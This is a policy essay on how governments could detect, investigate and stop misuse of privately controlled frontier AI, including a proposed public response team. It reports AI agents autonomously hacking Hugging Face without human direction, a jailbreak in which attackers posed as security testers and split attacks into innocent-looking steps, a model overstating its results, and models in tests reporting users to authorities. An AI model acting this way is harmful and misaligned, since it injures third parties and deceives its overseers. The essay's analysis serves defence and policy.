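# State capacity to counter the misuse of privately controlled AI

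## Dangerous AI in private hands and the state's part in stopping its misuse

A handful of companies, most of them American, build and own frontier models, the AI systems at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. These companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, decide who may use their models and on what terms, and governments mostly have no part in these decisions. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic said that its new model, Mythos, was far ahead of others in cybersecurity and that the company was not comfortable releasing it to the public. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic chose which organisations could use the model and briefed senior American officials on what it could do.

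The state is still responsible for protecting the public when AI is in private hands. If someone uses a model to break into a hospital's network or plan a biological attack, people will expect the police, the intelligence services and the health authorities to deal with it, though none of these built the model or holds the records of its use. One proposed remedy is a response team, a standing public body or a unit within one, to detect, investigate and stop harmful uses of AI systems that the state does not own. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar unit for the United States, which would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate government departments and alert national security advisers in an emergency.

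### State capacity

Whether such a team could do its job depends on state capacity, a government's actual ability to carry out what it decides or has a duty to do. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama made the idea usable in *What Is Governance?* (2013), which defined governance as a government's "ability to make and enforce rules, and to deliver services", whether or not the government is democratic. He left out whether its aims were good so that he could judge execution separately from goals.

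Fukuyama proposed judging a bureaucracy on its capacity and its autonomy. Capacity means its resources and the professionalism of its staff, and autonomy means how much freedom politicians give officials to decide how to do the work. Skilled officials do better with a broad instruction and few rules, while an agency full of incompetent or self-dealing appointees needs strict rules. Fukuyama also warned against giving a whole country a single score, because capacity varies widely between tasks. Brazil's federal government, for example, has a mixed reputation but contains well-known "islands of excellence". Similarly, a state that collects taxes well may have no one who knows how to cut off a misused AI model.

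*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies this task-by-task view to AI. It describes state capacity as the bottleneck in a crisis and divides the government's job into response functions, each a single action on a single target. "Shut off a deployed model" would be one such function, and capacity is then how well a given government is equipped to perform it.

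Governments can create legal authority much faster than they can build the capacity to use it. GSDRC's *The missing dimension of stateness* summarises an earlier work in which Fukuyama separated a state's scope (the functions and goals it takes on) from its strength (its ability to plan, execute and enforce). A president can widen the scope by signing an order. Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise computer-crime cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). But the order does not supply prosecutors with engineers who can reconstruct what an AI system did.

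A government that has access to AI models but lacks the capacity to test them has the same weakness. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a government testing centre examine their models before release. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gold that the centre had far fewer staff and far less computing power than the companies, though she thought the agreements might bring it more resources. The next month, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments. In Fukuyama's terms, this took away the centre's autonomy but not its capacity, since its staff continued to test models internally.

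A government can counter the misuse of an AI system without owning it, just as governments investigate air crashes without owning airlines. A government that bought or seized a frontier model would still need people who could run it and people who could recognise an attack made with someone else's model.

Five American bodies recur in the debate:

- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the testing centre just described, a civilian body in the Commerce Department that evaluates models under voluntary agreements with their developers.
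- The NSA, the National Security Agency, is the electronic intelligence agency, and it has taken a key role in the government's new voluntary model-testing programme, as reported by DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.
- CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps civilian agencies and the operators of power grids, hospitals and the like to defend their networks.
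- The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, decides which advanced chips American firms may sell abroad.
- The FBI investigates federal crimes, computer intrusions among them.

In late September 2026 an executive order required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", a change that TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* describes as linguistic. CAISI's official page is now headed *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but most of the literature uses the older name.

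### Where someone can stop a model

What a state can do about a misused model depends a good deal on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls or rents. The customer never possesses the model, but sends a request over the internet and gets an answer back. Someone can intervene at four points between the request and the answer.

The developer's first control is over accounts. It can see which account sent a request, close that account, and keep the records for investigators. The second control is the model's safeguards, which include refusals trained into the model and filters that screen its inputs and outputs. A user may find a way around them, known as a jailbreak, but the developer can patch the gap once it knows. The third control is stopping the servers, which either the developer or the cloud company that rents them out can do. This is cruder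 because it withdraws the model from everyone at once, including honest users. The last control is over the specialised chips inside the servers. Export controls on these chips affect who will be able to run large models at scale in the coming years, but do not help against an attack already under way.

Private companies control the accounts, the safeguards and the servers. A government that wants to use them has to ask the companies, or have the legal power to order them to cooperate.

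A developer loses most of its control over an open-weight model. It has published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can download a copy and run it without an account that the developer could close. The copy includes the model's safeguards, but its new owner can remove them by fine-tuning (a short round of further training), which *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says takes little money or effort. Well-meaning users can even weaken the safeguards by accident. No one can recall the model, because shutting down the developer's servers does not affect copies on other people's machines.

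Licence terms are a weak safeguard against misuse. Özcan and colleagues cite an allegation that Chinese military users worked with Meta's open-weight models although the licence expressly forbade it. Controlling access to chips still has some value, because many people who run large models rent hardware from cloud companies, which can cut them off. This does not stop someone who owns enough hardware to run the models.

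Open-weight models are also close behind closed ones. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by roughly 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, with the gap likely to narrow. The figure is old for this field, but if it is even roughly right, controlling a dangerous ability through accounts and servers works only temporarily, after which a response team has to concentrate on catching the attacker and protecting the target.

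### Four kinds of misuser

Misuse means the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or organisation to cause serious harm. Many kinds of people might do this. For a government, the practical difference between them is their relationship to the company that made the model, because that determines who will help stop them.

The simplest case is misuse by an outside customer. Wasil and colleagues imagine users who get around the safeguards of a publicly released model to develop a biological weapon. Here the company is the state's natural ally, because it has the records, can cut the users off, and has strong commercial reasons to do so. Their interests don't match perfectly, since reporting the misuse promptly to the police also means admitting that the safeguards failed.

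If someone steals a model's weights, the company that hosted the model can do much less to help. Once the thief runs the copy on other computers, he can use it like an open-weight model. The company can still explain what the model is capable of and perhaps how the weights got out, but it can no longer monitor or stop the thief's use of them. Wasil and colleagues warn that such a theft could significantly undermine the government's ability to respond. The useful allies are then the cloud companies whose machines may be running the stolen copy, and police forces in other countries. Mengesha and colleagues examine a related scenario, in which a model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Their questions for governments also apply to theft: who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what power would it have over the firm that rents out the machines?

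The misuser may also be an insider. If he is a single employee acting behind his employer's back, the company will want to catch him as much as the state does. If the company's own leaders are the misusers, say a chief executive who turns the model to political ends, the company is no ally, because the suspects are the people who would receive the government's request. They hold the account records, can switch off safeguards for their own use, and direct the servers, so they control every point at which the company could stop a customer's misuse.

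The state then has to find help inside the company but outside its chain of command, most obviously from employees who report wrongdoing. In one scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, which concerns a dangerous system rather than dangerous managers, worried employees stay quiet because they do not know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. The paper recommends regular government interviews with staff, a hotline whose operators understand AI, and auditors who work inside the company with privileged access, like the resident inspectors in nuclear plants. If the developer rents its computers from an outside cloud company rather than running its own data centres, that company could help as well.

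Governments seem least ready for this case. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, existing institutions could partly absorb crises involving biology or cyberattacks but were much less prepared for concentration of power and loss of control over an AI system. This evidence is thin because the researchers assigned the ratings themselves, covered 13 of 65 response functions, and rated each at most twice. But it fits the argument from control points, since agencies have long practice in dealing with cyberattacks and disease outbreaks but none in acting against the management of an AI company.

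A foreign state can gain access to dangerous AI in several ways. Its operatives may open ordinary accounts with an American company, which can then help much as it would against any other customer. They may steal a model's weights. They may also use their own state's model or one that anyone can download, and then no domestic company can cut off their access. Arrest warrants and court orders are of little use against another government's officers, so the defending state has to rely on its own intelligence agencies, allied governments and whoever defends the targets. Before it can respond in any other way, it needs attribution, which means establishing who was behind an attack and which system they used.

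### A break-in that no one ordered

These categories assume that a human meant to do harm. In July 2026 a large intrusion turned out not to fit them. The victim was Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models and datasets. Its July 16 notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), described an attack that AI agents (models that take actions on computers by themselves) had carried out from end to end. By then the company had reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible, or whether the attacker had jailbroken a hosted model or was running an open-weight one.

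Four days later OpenAI connected the attack to its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described "dangerous actions that no human directed". METR, an outside research group, investigated at OpenAI's request, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) likewise found that OpenAI's agents had coordinated a hack lasting several days. About 700 agents took part, according to the summary of METR's findings in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

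So this was not misuse, because nobody at OpenAI set out to harm Hugging Face, even though the company ran the tests deliberately and with reduced safeguards. Recklessness with a dangerous system should arguably count too, and the law may well end up punishing it. Alabama's attorney general has opened an investigation into OpenAI, and Ballard Spahr argues that the federal computer-crime statute could support liability whether one blames a rogue system or human overconfidence. Another law firm, Alston & Bird (2026), is more cautious. It notes that a human who knowingly did the same would have committed a crime, but that the question is harder when the actor is an agent with no malicious intent. Either way, a company can be liable for harm it never intended, and it seems better to reserve "misuse" for intended harm.

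A response team would probably have been called to this incident even though it was not misuse. Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI noticed what its agent had done only well after the threat was contained and the FBI alerted. At that point the evidence was equally consistent with a customer using a jailbreak, a thief with stolen weights, or a foreign intelligence service. Investigators learn intent late, so a team that waited for proof of malice would have missed this incident and would be slow to respond to real misuse. Whatever the intent, the team first has to limit the damage, find out which model is involved, and reach whoever can stop it. The cases differ only after that. Once OpenAI knew, it quarantined the model's weights itself, which a criminal customer or a hostile government would not have done.

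Answering such calls widens the team's scope to include accidents and runaway systems, which may be the harder part of its job. In the same small pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 response functions rated, while biological scenarios depended on few. A reasonable compromise is for the team to respond to any serious attack that involves AI until it knows the cause, with a separate legal rule for who takes over if the cause is an accident.

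The incident also showed how much investigators depend on AI companies. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, the providers' filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender studying malicious code from an attacker writing it. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which they ran on their own machines. A public team would face the same obstacle unless it had made arrangements beforehand.

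OpenAI held the evidence. It let two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both research groups, work on its premises for a total of six days. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, the week when many of the key events occurred. OpenAI's own timeline runs from May 12 to July 19. OpenAI was cooperating when it set these limits, so investigators who suspected the company's own leaders could hardly expect better access.

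## The argument for a public response team

The argument for a response team has five premises:

1. Some serious misuse will get past developers' safeguards.
2. Companies lack the legal authority, the secret intelligence and the incentive to stop it alone.
3. Existing agencies cannot act fast enough.
4. A government cannot improvise the ability in a crisis.
5. A standing team adds something that regulation, liability and general resilience do not.

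Each premise rules out a cheaper alternative to a standing team. If safeguards always worked, there would be nothing to respond to. If companies or existing agencies could handle the failures, a new team would only duplicate their work. If a government could assemble a team in a week or two, it would have no reason to pay for one in quiet years. Even a government that accepts these premises might get more from spending the money on protecting hospital networks, so the argument also has to show what a team would add.

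### Misuse that gets past the safeguards

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers were using its model Claude to break into networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

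Claude's training should have made it refuse. The hackers got around this by telling Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing a client's defences. Their software also split each attack into small jobs that looked innocent on their own, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked. The software kept track of the whole attack, which Claude never saw.

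Humans chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and getting in. A human spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and giving approval. But Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

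All this is Anthropic's account of its own product, and readers have to take the attribution to China on trust. But the central point, that the safeguards failed for long enough for a campaign to get under way, is easier to believe because it embarrasses the company.

The method has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, found it in every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One operator, whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage, had AI agents check whether security products were detecting his malware and, if so, rewrite it until it evaded them again. He also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

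One finding in the same report counts against the premise. Anthropic saw no malicious hacking with Fable and Mythos, its most capable and most heavily guarded models. The only misuse of that class of model was a case of illicit distillation, or training another model on its answers. Better safeguards may therefore solve the problem, but attackers did not need the best models, and older ones remain on sale. Anthropic can also count only the misuse it notices. It banned 832 accounts for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026, which is evidence both that its detection system works and that many people attempt misuse.

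The harm that could follow from a failed safeguard depends partly on what the model can do for someone it obeys. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, measures this. In its test "The Last Ones", a model has to take over a simulated corporate network through a 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that an early version of Mythos was the first model to complete the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

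A month later a newer version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could finish "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, so more than one company had a model with this ability.

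These networks are easier to attack than many real ones. They have no defenders watching, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and it starts with a foothold inside. AISI therefore would not say whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system. Many hospitals, schools and small public agencies don't have well-defended systems, so the results are still a concern for them.

The evidence for biology is much weaker. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a sequence of laboratory tasks with or without AI. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent in the other group, or four people against five if the groups were about the same size. With so few completions, the trial cannot rule out a modest effect in either direction, but it would have shown if AI had turned novices into competent virologists.

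The models in the trial dated from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. Some experts already found the models of that time worrying. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. But the trial suggests that knowing the answer is still far from getting the experiment to work.

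People do seem to be trying to use AI to develop biological weapons. An Associated Press story carried by WDBO reports that Anthropic blocked research that could have led to such weapons, though in that case the safeguards worked. The premise is well supported for cyberattacks, but a government that funds a team mainly because of biological weapons should know that it is taking a precaution against something that has not been shown to happen.

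### What companies cannot do alone

After detecting GTG-1002, Anthropic spent ten days working out how far the campaign extended. It banned accounts as it found them, warned victims where it thought this appropriate, and shared information with the authorities. A company has few other lawful options. It can't arrest anyone, seize a server or demand a competitor's records. Anthropic could see only what happened on Claude, so it would have lost track of hackers who switched to another company's model.

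Closing accounts is harder when attackers use someone else's, because the attack appears to the AI company to come from a legitimate customer. Anthropic's 2026 report describes criminals it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. They stole the keys that their victims used to pay for AI services, and used one of them to attack other organisations for about three weeks.

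Companies also know less than governments about who might attack and how. This point is central to *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), an essay co-written by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The essay distinguishes between checking whether a company's product is safe and working out what a hostile state or group could do with the most advanced models. A hostile state might train its own model on military or police data that no company has. Studying that threat requires classified intelligence and brings no profit, so companies are unlikely to do it unprompted.

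Zelikow and colleagues therefore want the state to build countermeasures itself, with the companies' help. They compare this to vaccine research, in which scientists handle dangerous viruses in secure laboratories because they can't design a vaccine otherwise. The AI equivalent would include training models to cause serious harm in order to learn how to stop them. Intelligence agencies would also learn what signs to look for when someone else is building such a model. Zelikow and colleagues admit that this work is "morally challenging" and say that governments would have to regulate its safety.

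This is more than a response team needs. The Hugging Face intrusion began with a company testing its own models, and a government laboratory would run the same risk with models designed to be more dangerous. To recognise an attack, a team probably needs to know what existing models can do when unrestrained, which AISI already tests. The argument for independent public expertise is strong and does not depend on the more dangerous proposal.

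Incentives are a further problem. Egan and colleagues note that the leading American developers have published voluntary frameworks for managing dangerous abilities, but that these are becoming more expensive to follow. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, it published a short safety document three weeks late and a fuller one more than a month after the release, despite an earlier promise of openness.

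Openness can even hurt a company, which gives companies a reason to look less hard for problems. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4, in tests that encouraged it to take initiative, often tried to report serious wrongdoing by users to the police or journalists. Anthropic drew criticism for this, although later tests found that several competitors' models sometimes did the same. Egan and colleagues also cite a report that lawyers advised one frontier developer not to help the government test for weapons risks, because the results might expose it to liability or regulation.

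Defenders of the companies have a good answer to some of this, because Anthropic says it detected GTG-1002 itself, and no agency has the same records or as many people who understand the model. Zelikow and colleagues concede that public institutions have no prospect of matching the companies' money, staff and knowledge, and they expect private companies to do most of the work.

The argument assumes only that companies can't counter misuse alone. A fairly small public team could compare evidence from several developers, add what the intelligence services know, and ask a court for a warrant. Zelikow and colleagues similarly argue that government institutes need not repeat every expensive evaluation a company runs, but must be able to tell whether it was any good. A company's skill at catching customers who misuse its models is also of little use when its own leaders are the suspects.

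### The speed of existing agencies

AI has made some intrusions very fast. In cases Anthropic published in 2026, one attacker went from a single token stolen from a developer, a kind of digital pass, to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

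CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, has the fastest American power that Egan and colleagues describe. It can issue emergency directives that force federal agencies to act within hours or days, and in 2024 it gave them two days to disconnect a vulnerable remote-access product. But these directives bind only civilian agencies and the contractors who run systems for them. CISA cannot use one to make an AI company close an account or a hospital patch its servers. It publishes the directives and encourages other organisations to follow them.

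Other tools are much slower. An agency must normally publish a new rule at least 30 days before it takes effect, unless it can show good cause for an exception. In April 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, published its findings on a breach of Microsoft's cloud that had happened almost a year earlier. It completed three investigations before the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. The board's slowness is only partly relevant, since its job was to learn lessons afterwards. Its lack of power to compel companies matters more here. When it looked into Chinese intrusions at telecommunications companies, the companies became reluctant to share information, and the board could not force them to.

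A sceptic might reply that a response team would also be too slow, and this is surely right about individual break-ins. If the attacker needs three hours, only the victim's own defences can stop him, because a public team will still be working out whom to contact. Even Anthropic, which had complete records of what its model had done, spent ten days investigating GTG-1002.

However, campaigns last longer than single break-ins. The criminals with the stolen key kept going for three weeks, and the GTG-1002 hackers worked through a list of targets. A team that joined on the second day might still protect later victims. So the premise holds only in a narrower form, which is that agencies are too slow to stop a campaign because their quickest powers do not reach the private companies that could end it.

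Even this argument rests on the powers that agencies have, not on a record of failure, since Egan and colleagues describe no AI attack that an existing agency could have stopped and didn't. They want to give CAISI, the government's testing centre, the lead on AI risks, rewrite CISA's response plans with the companies' help, and hold regular exercises. They would also replace the review board with a full-time one that could issue subpoenas (orders to hand over evidence). They are arguing for a standing ability rather than a wholly new body, and an existing agency could house it if given the powers and staff.

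### Four months of warning

New dangerous abilities usually appear first in the most advanced hosted models and later in open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. A government that tests the leading models therefore knows roughly what will soon be available to everyone, and has until then to prepare.

The warning period is short. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the gap between open-weight and closed models at about four months. In July, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Both figures are near the bottom of the older range of 5 to 22 months.

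AISI reported the first completion of "The Last Ones" in April 2026. If the usual gap applies to this test, an open-weight model should complete it between August and November 2026. This estimate is rough because the gap is an average over many tasks, and a particular ability could arrive earlier or later.

The warnings also overlap. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long the tasks take human experts, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The newest models then beat this trend. At that pace, by the time open-weight models catch up, frontier models can complete tasks two or three times as long. The exact figure is uncertain because AISI has only six test tasks of eight hours or more. But even at half that pace, a government would still be preparing for one new ability when the next appeared.

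What could a team finish in four months? Past experience gives some idea.

| Task | Time taken | Possible in four months? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a vulnerable product across federal civilian agencies | 2 days | Yes | Egan and colleagues |
| Trace an AI-run hacking campaign and ban its accounts | 10 days | Yes | Anthropic |
| Bring a federal rule into force after publishing it | At least 30 days, barring an exception | Only if officials have a draft ready | Egan and colleagues |
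| Get from a first exercise with AI companies to a published playbook | 7 months | No | Egan and colleagues |
| Review a major intrusion and publish the findings | Almost a year | No | Egan and colleagues |
| Build a government testing institute | Still learning the work after a year | No | Zelikow and colleagues |

In the first month, a team that already had staff, security clearances and computers could test the new model, with its safeguards removed, against copies of the systems most at risk and record what an attack looks like from the victim's side. It could spend the second month warning software makers and the operators of exposed networks so they could start repairs. That would leave two months to agree with developers and cloud companies on emergency contacts and records, rehearse an attack with them, and fix whatever went wrong. This timetable is an estimate and is probably optimistic.

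A government that began by hiring the team would use up all four months before anyone had tested anything. Even though CISA was an existing agency with willing partners, it took seven months to produce a playbook, from the first exercise in June 2024 to publication in January 2025. Four months is also far too short to replace the old equipment in a country's hospitals, whoever is in charge.

The British and American AI testing institutes are one good counterexample. Zelikow and colleagues describe them as "brilliantly improvised" after AI's sudden progress in 2023, so governments can improvise when they care enough. But in the same essay, written in December 2024 when the institutes were little more than a year old, Zelikow and colleagues judged that most such bodies still lacked proper funding and were only beginning to learn how to evaluate products. Even a very successful improvised institution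 can therefore arrive too late for the crisis that prompted it.

Borrowing experts for a crisis is quicker than setting up a public team. Outside researchers were working in OpenAI's offices within weeks of the Hugging Face intrusion, though on OpenAI's terms. An agreement made in advance could have set better terms.

Some kinds of misuse give no warning period. GTG-1002 used ordinary accounts with a leading developer, and a thief who steals a new model's weights has its capabilities on the day of the theft. These cases strengthen the argument for having a team ready. The argument would be weaker if open-weight developers fell two years behind the leading ones or stopped publishing their best models, because a government could then wait for a specific danger to appear before hiring for it.

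### What a team adds to other defences

Even if all of this is right, a government could still leave the problem to regulation, the courts and better general protection, which it needs anyway.

Regulation works mostly before harm occurs. It can require developers to test their models, protect whistleblowers and report dangerous events, but it has little power over a thief or a foreign intelligence service. Egan and colleagues describe California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires developers to report critical incidents to the state's emergency services. But such a report does little good unless the person reading it understands what has happened and knows whom to call.

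If the regulator also did this work, companies would probably tell it less, because it may fine them for what they disclose. Zelikow and colleagues advise against combining threat evaluation with regulation in their own proposal, because evaluators have to see companies' secrets and should keep regulators at arm's length.

Liability for damages gives developers a reason to be careful. Zelikow and colleagues suggest that if a government institute found that a product's catastrophic risks far outweighed its usefulness, lawsuits could bankrupt even the largest companies that sold it. But courts act after the damage is done, and a foreign spy will ignore their judgments. Fear of lawsuits can also make companies secretive, as the legal advice about weapons testing suggests.

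Resilience is a much more serious rival. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make the case for it in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By resilience they mean a society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm from any source. Their earlier *AI as Normal Technology*, also published by the institute, argued that people can keep AI under control without drastic policies.

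Their target is what they call extraordinary intervention, which they treat as a matter of degree. A measure is more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, if it burdens companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, and if it bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency powers. Stopping a company from releasing a model because somebody might misuse it meets the first two conditions, and doing so by presidential decree also meets the third.

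Kapoor and Narayanan think such measures will be expensive and will fail. Controlling nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It has worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent material. The basic techniques are public, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the best models are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones, which fits the newer estimates.

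To widen the gap, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to hosted ones, then perhaps the movement of researchers. If someone found a much cheaper way to train models, the whole barrier would fail at once, leaving society exposed because it had neglected its other defences.

History also supports their case. In the 1990s the American government treated encryption software as a dangerous export, proposed compulsory back doors, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

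Automated tools that find software flaws far faster than any human have been freely available for years. Defenders used them too, with the advantage of full access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that such transitions were not painless, and recall that 15-year-olds once brought down major shopping sites. But computer security recovered through better software, faster patching and rewards for people who reported flaws, without restricting who could own a computer.

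For biology they recommend stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and paying trusted experts to look for holes in both. Unlike closing accounts, these measures work against someone with an open-weight model, a stolen model or no AI at all. The result of Hong and colleagues' trial fits this view, since the novices' difficulty seems to have been in the laboratory, where physical controls can still stop them.

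This is a powerful objection to a team whose main tool is restricting models, but a much weaker one to a team that detects and investigates attacks. Such a team would be fairly normal government by Kapoor and Narayanan's own three tests, because it would act on harm that has already begun, pursue the attacker rather than the developer, and work under an ordinary statute.

Their programme also depends on something like a public response team. They write that resilience needs early-warning systems, cooperation between agencies, and a government that quickly gets information to the people who must defend themselves. They admit that the federal government is not known for being good at any of this, and that decades of accumulated vetoes and procedures have "hobbled" American state capacity. Choosing resilience therefore doesn't entirely remove the need for a response team, because somebody has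 to run the early-warning system.

People still disagree about whether the history of computer security will repeat itself. In the past, when defenders learned to recognise a piece of malware, the attacker had to spend time and money writing another. The Russian espionage operator's AI agents wrote the replacements automatically. Anthropic concludes that a capable attacker can now, "at least in theory", get around new defences faster than defenders can put them in place. If so, blocking each attack is no longer enough, and somebody also has to find the attacker and cut off his access to the model, seize his servers or arrest him.

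If Anthropic is wrong and defenders with equally good AI keep up, Kapoor and Narayanan's approach depends less on help from investigators. One operator's workflow, as described by a company that sells AI for defence, is not enough evidence to determine whether defenders can keep up.

A response team's control over accounts and servers lasts only while the dangerous ability is confined to hosted models, perhaps four to seven months at a time, while a hospital that has replaced its old systems is safer against every attacker for years. A government that can afford either a team or new hospital systems, but not both, should probably begin with the hospitals. This choice is less pressing in the United States than in most other countries because American security budgets are large. A small team that spent much of its time telling hospitals what to fix first would also make the spending on hospitals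 more effective.

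## What a response team would have to do

To counter an act of misuse, somebody has to find out about it, confirm it, attribute it, decide what to do, contain the harm, repair the damage and learn from what happened. Companies and victims carry out many of these steps themselves, so a response team spends much of its time passing facts and decisions between organisations. A hypothetical attack on hospitals shows how this works and where it can fail.

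### One attack, from first alarm to final review

Suppose a criminal opens an account with an American AI developer and tells its hosted model that he is testing hospitals' security on their behalf. With the model's help, he breaks into one hospital network after another, locks the patient records and demands payment. When the developer closes his account, he continues with an open-weight model. The first half of this scenario has a precedent. In August 2025, Anthropic reported a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, its programming tool, according to a submission by Good Ancestors to the Australian government.

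When an attacker uses an AI model in a ransomware attack on a hospital, the hospital and the model's developer each know only part of what is happening on the first morning. The hospital's technicians find locked records and a ransom note, but no sign that an AI model helped. The developer's monitoring staff see an account scanning many networks, which is also routine work for security firms. If the hospital phones the FBI and the developer does nothing, the FBI will probably treat the case as ordinary ransomware. A response team learns of the misuse only if the same people receive both reports.

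The team compares the times of the account's requests with the hospital's network logs to confirm the connection. But the hospital may have wiped its machines in the rush to get them working again, and the developer's lawyers may want a court order before they release a customer's data. If the team wrongly links the account to the attack, it could cut off a security firm in the middle of a legitimate test.

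Investigators can usually identify the model before they identify the person using it. The developer can find the account within minutes, but the criminal may have paid with a stolen card or be using another victim's account. FBI agents then have to trace the payments and IP addresses, perhaps for months. The team can act before they finish, because the developer can close an account without knowing who is behind it.

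Deciding when to close the criminal's account is hard. If the developer closes it immediately, the criminal will know that someone has noticed him, and the team will no longer see whom he plans to attack next. If the developer waits, another hospital may lose its records. The FBI may want more time to build a case, while the hospitals will want the account closed. Somebody needs the authority to choose within an hour or so, and unless the government has settled beforehand who that is, the agencies will spend that time working out whose case it is. If the developer refuses to help, the choice also depends on whether the law lets the government order the account closed.

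Suppose the team finds a list of eleven hospitals in the account's records, phones all of them, and has the developer close the account that evening. This contains the attack for about a day, until the criminal downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented servers, where the developer can't see or stop anything he does. The team now needs help from the cloud company that owns the servers, if it can identify that company. If he runs the model on his own machines, the team has to rely on the police and on the hospitals' technicians, who can disconnect exposed systems and change stolen passwords. The phone calls therefore probably did more good than closing the account, because a hospital that has taken precautions is harder to attack with any model.

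The hospitals do most of the repair. They send ambulances elsewhere, restore their records from backups, and replace any stolen passwords, since the criminal will soon get back in if those still work. The maker of the software he exploited fixes the flaw once someone has reported it privately, so that other attackers don't learn of it.

Afterwards the developer fixes the jailbreak. Rival models may have the same weakness, so the team should share the details with their developers. It should also test whether open-weight models can carry out the whole attack. The developer's lawyers may object to sharing anything that a hospital could use in a lawsuit. If the findings come out almost a year after the attack, as the Cyber Safety Review Board's did after the Microsoft breach, attackers will already have moved on to newer models.

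### An incident regime in three phases

In this scenario, the government gets the developer's half of the information only if the developer chooses to share it. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a law that would remove this choice. The law would have three phases, modelled on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

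In the preparatory phase, before releasing a frontier model, a developer has to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security, with evidence for each claim. An incident is any event that weakens one of the claims. If the developer in the hospital story had claimed that its safeguards withstand jailbreaks, the criminal's lie about security testing would have disproved that claim, and the developer would have had to report it even before any hospital lost its records.

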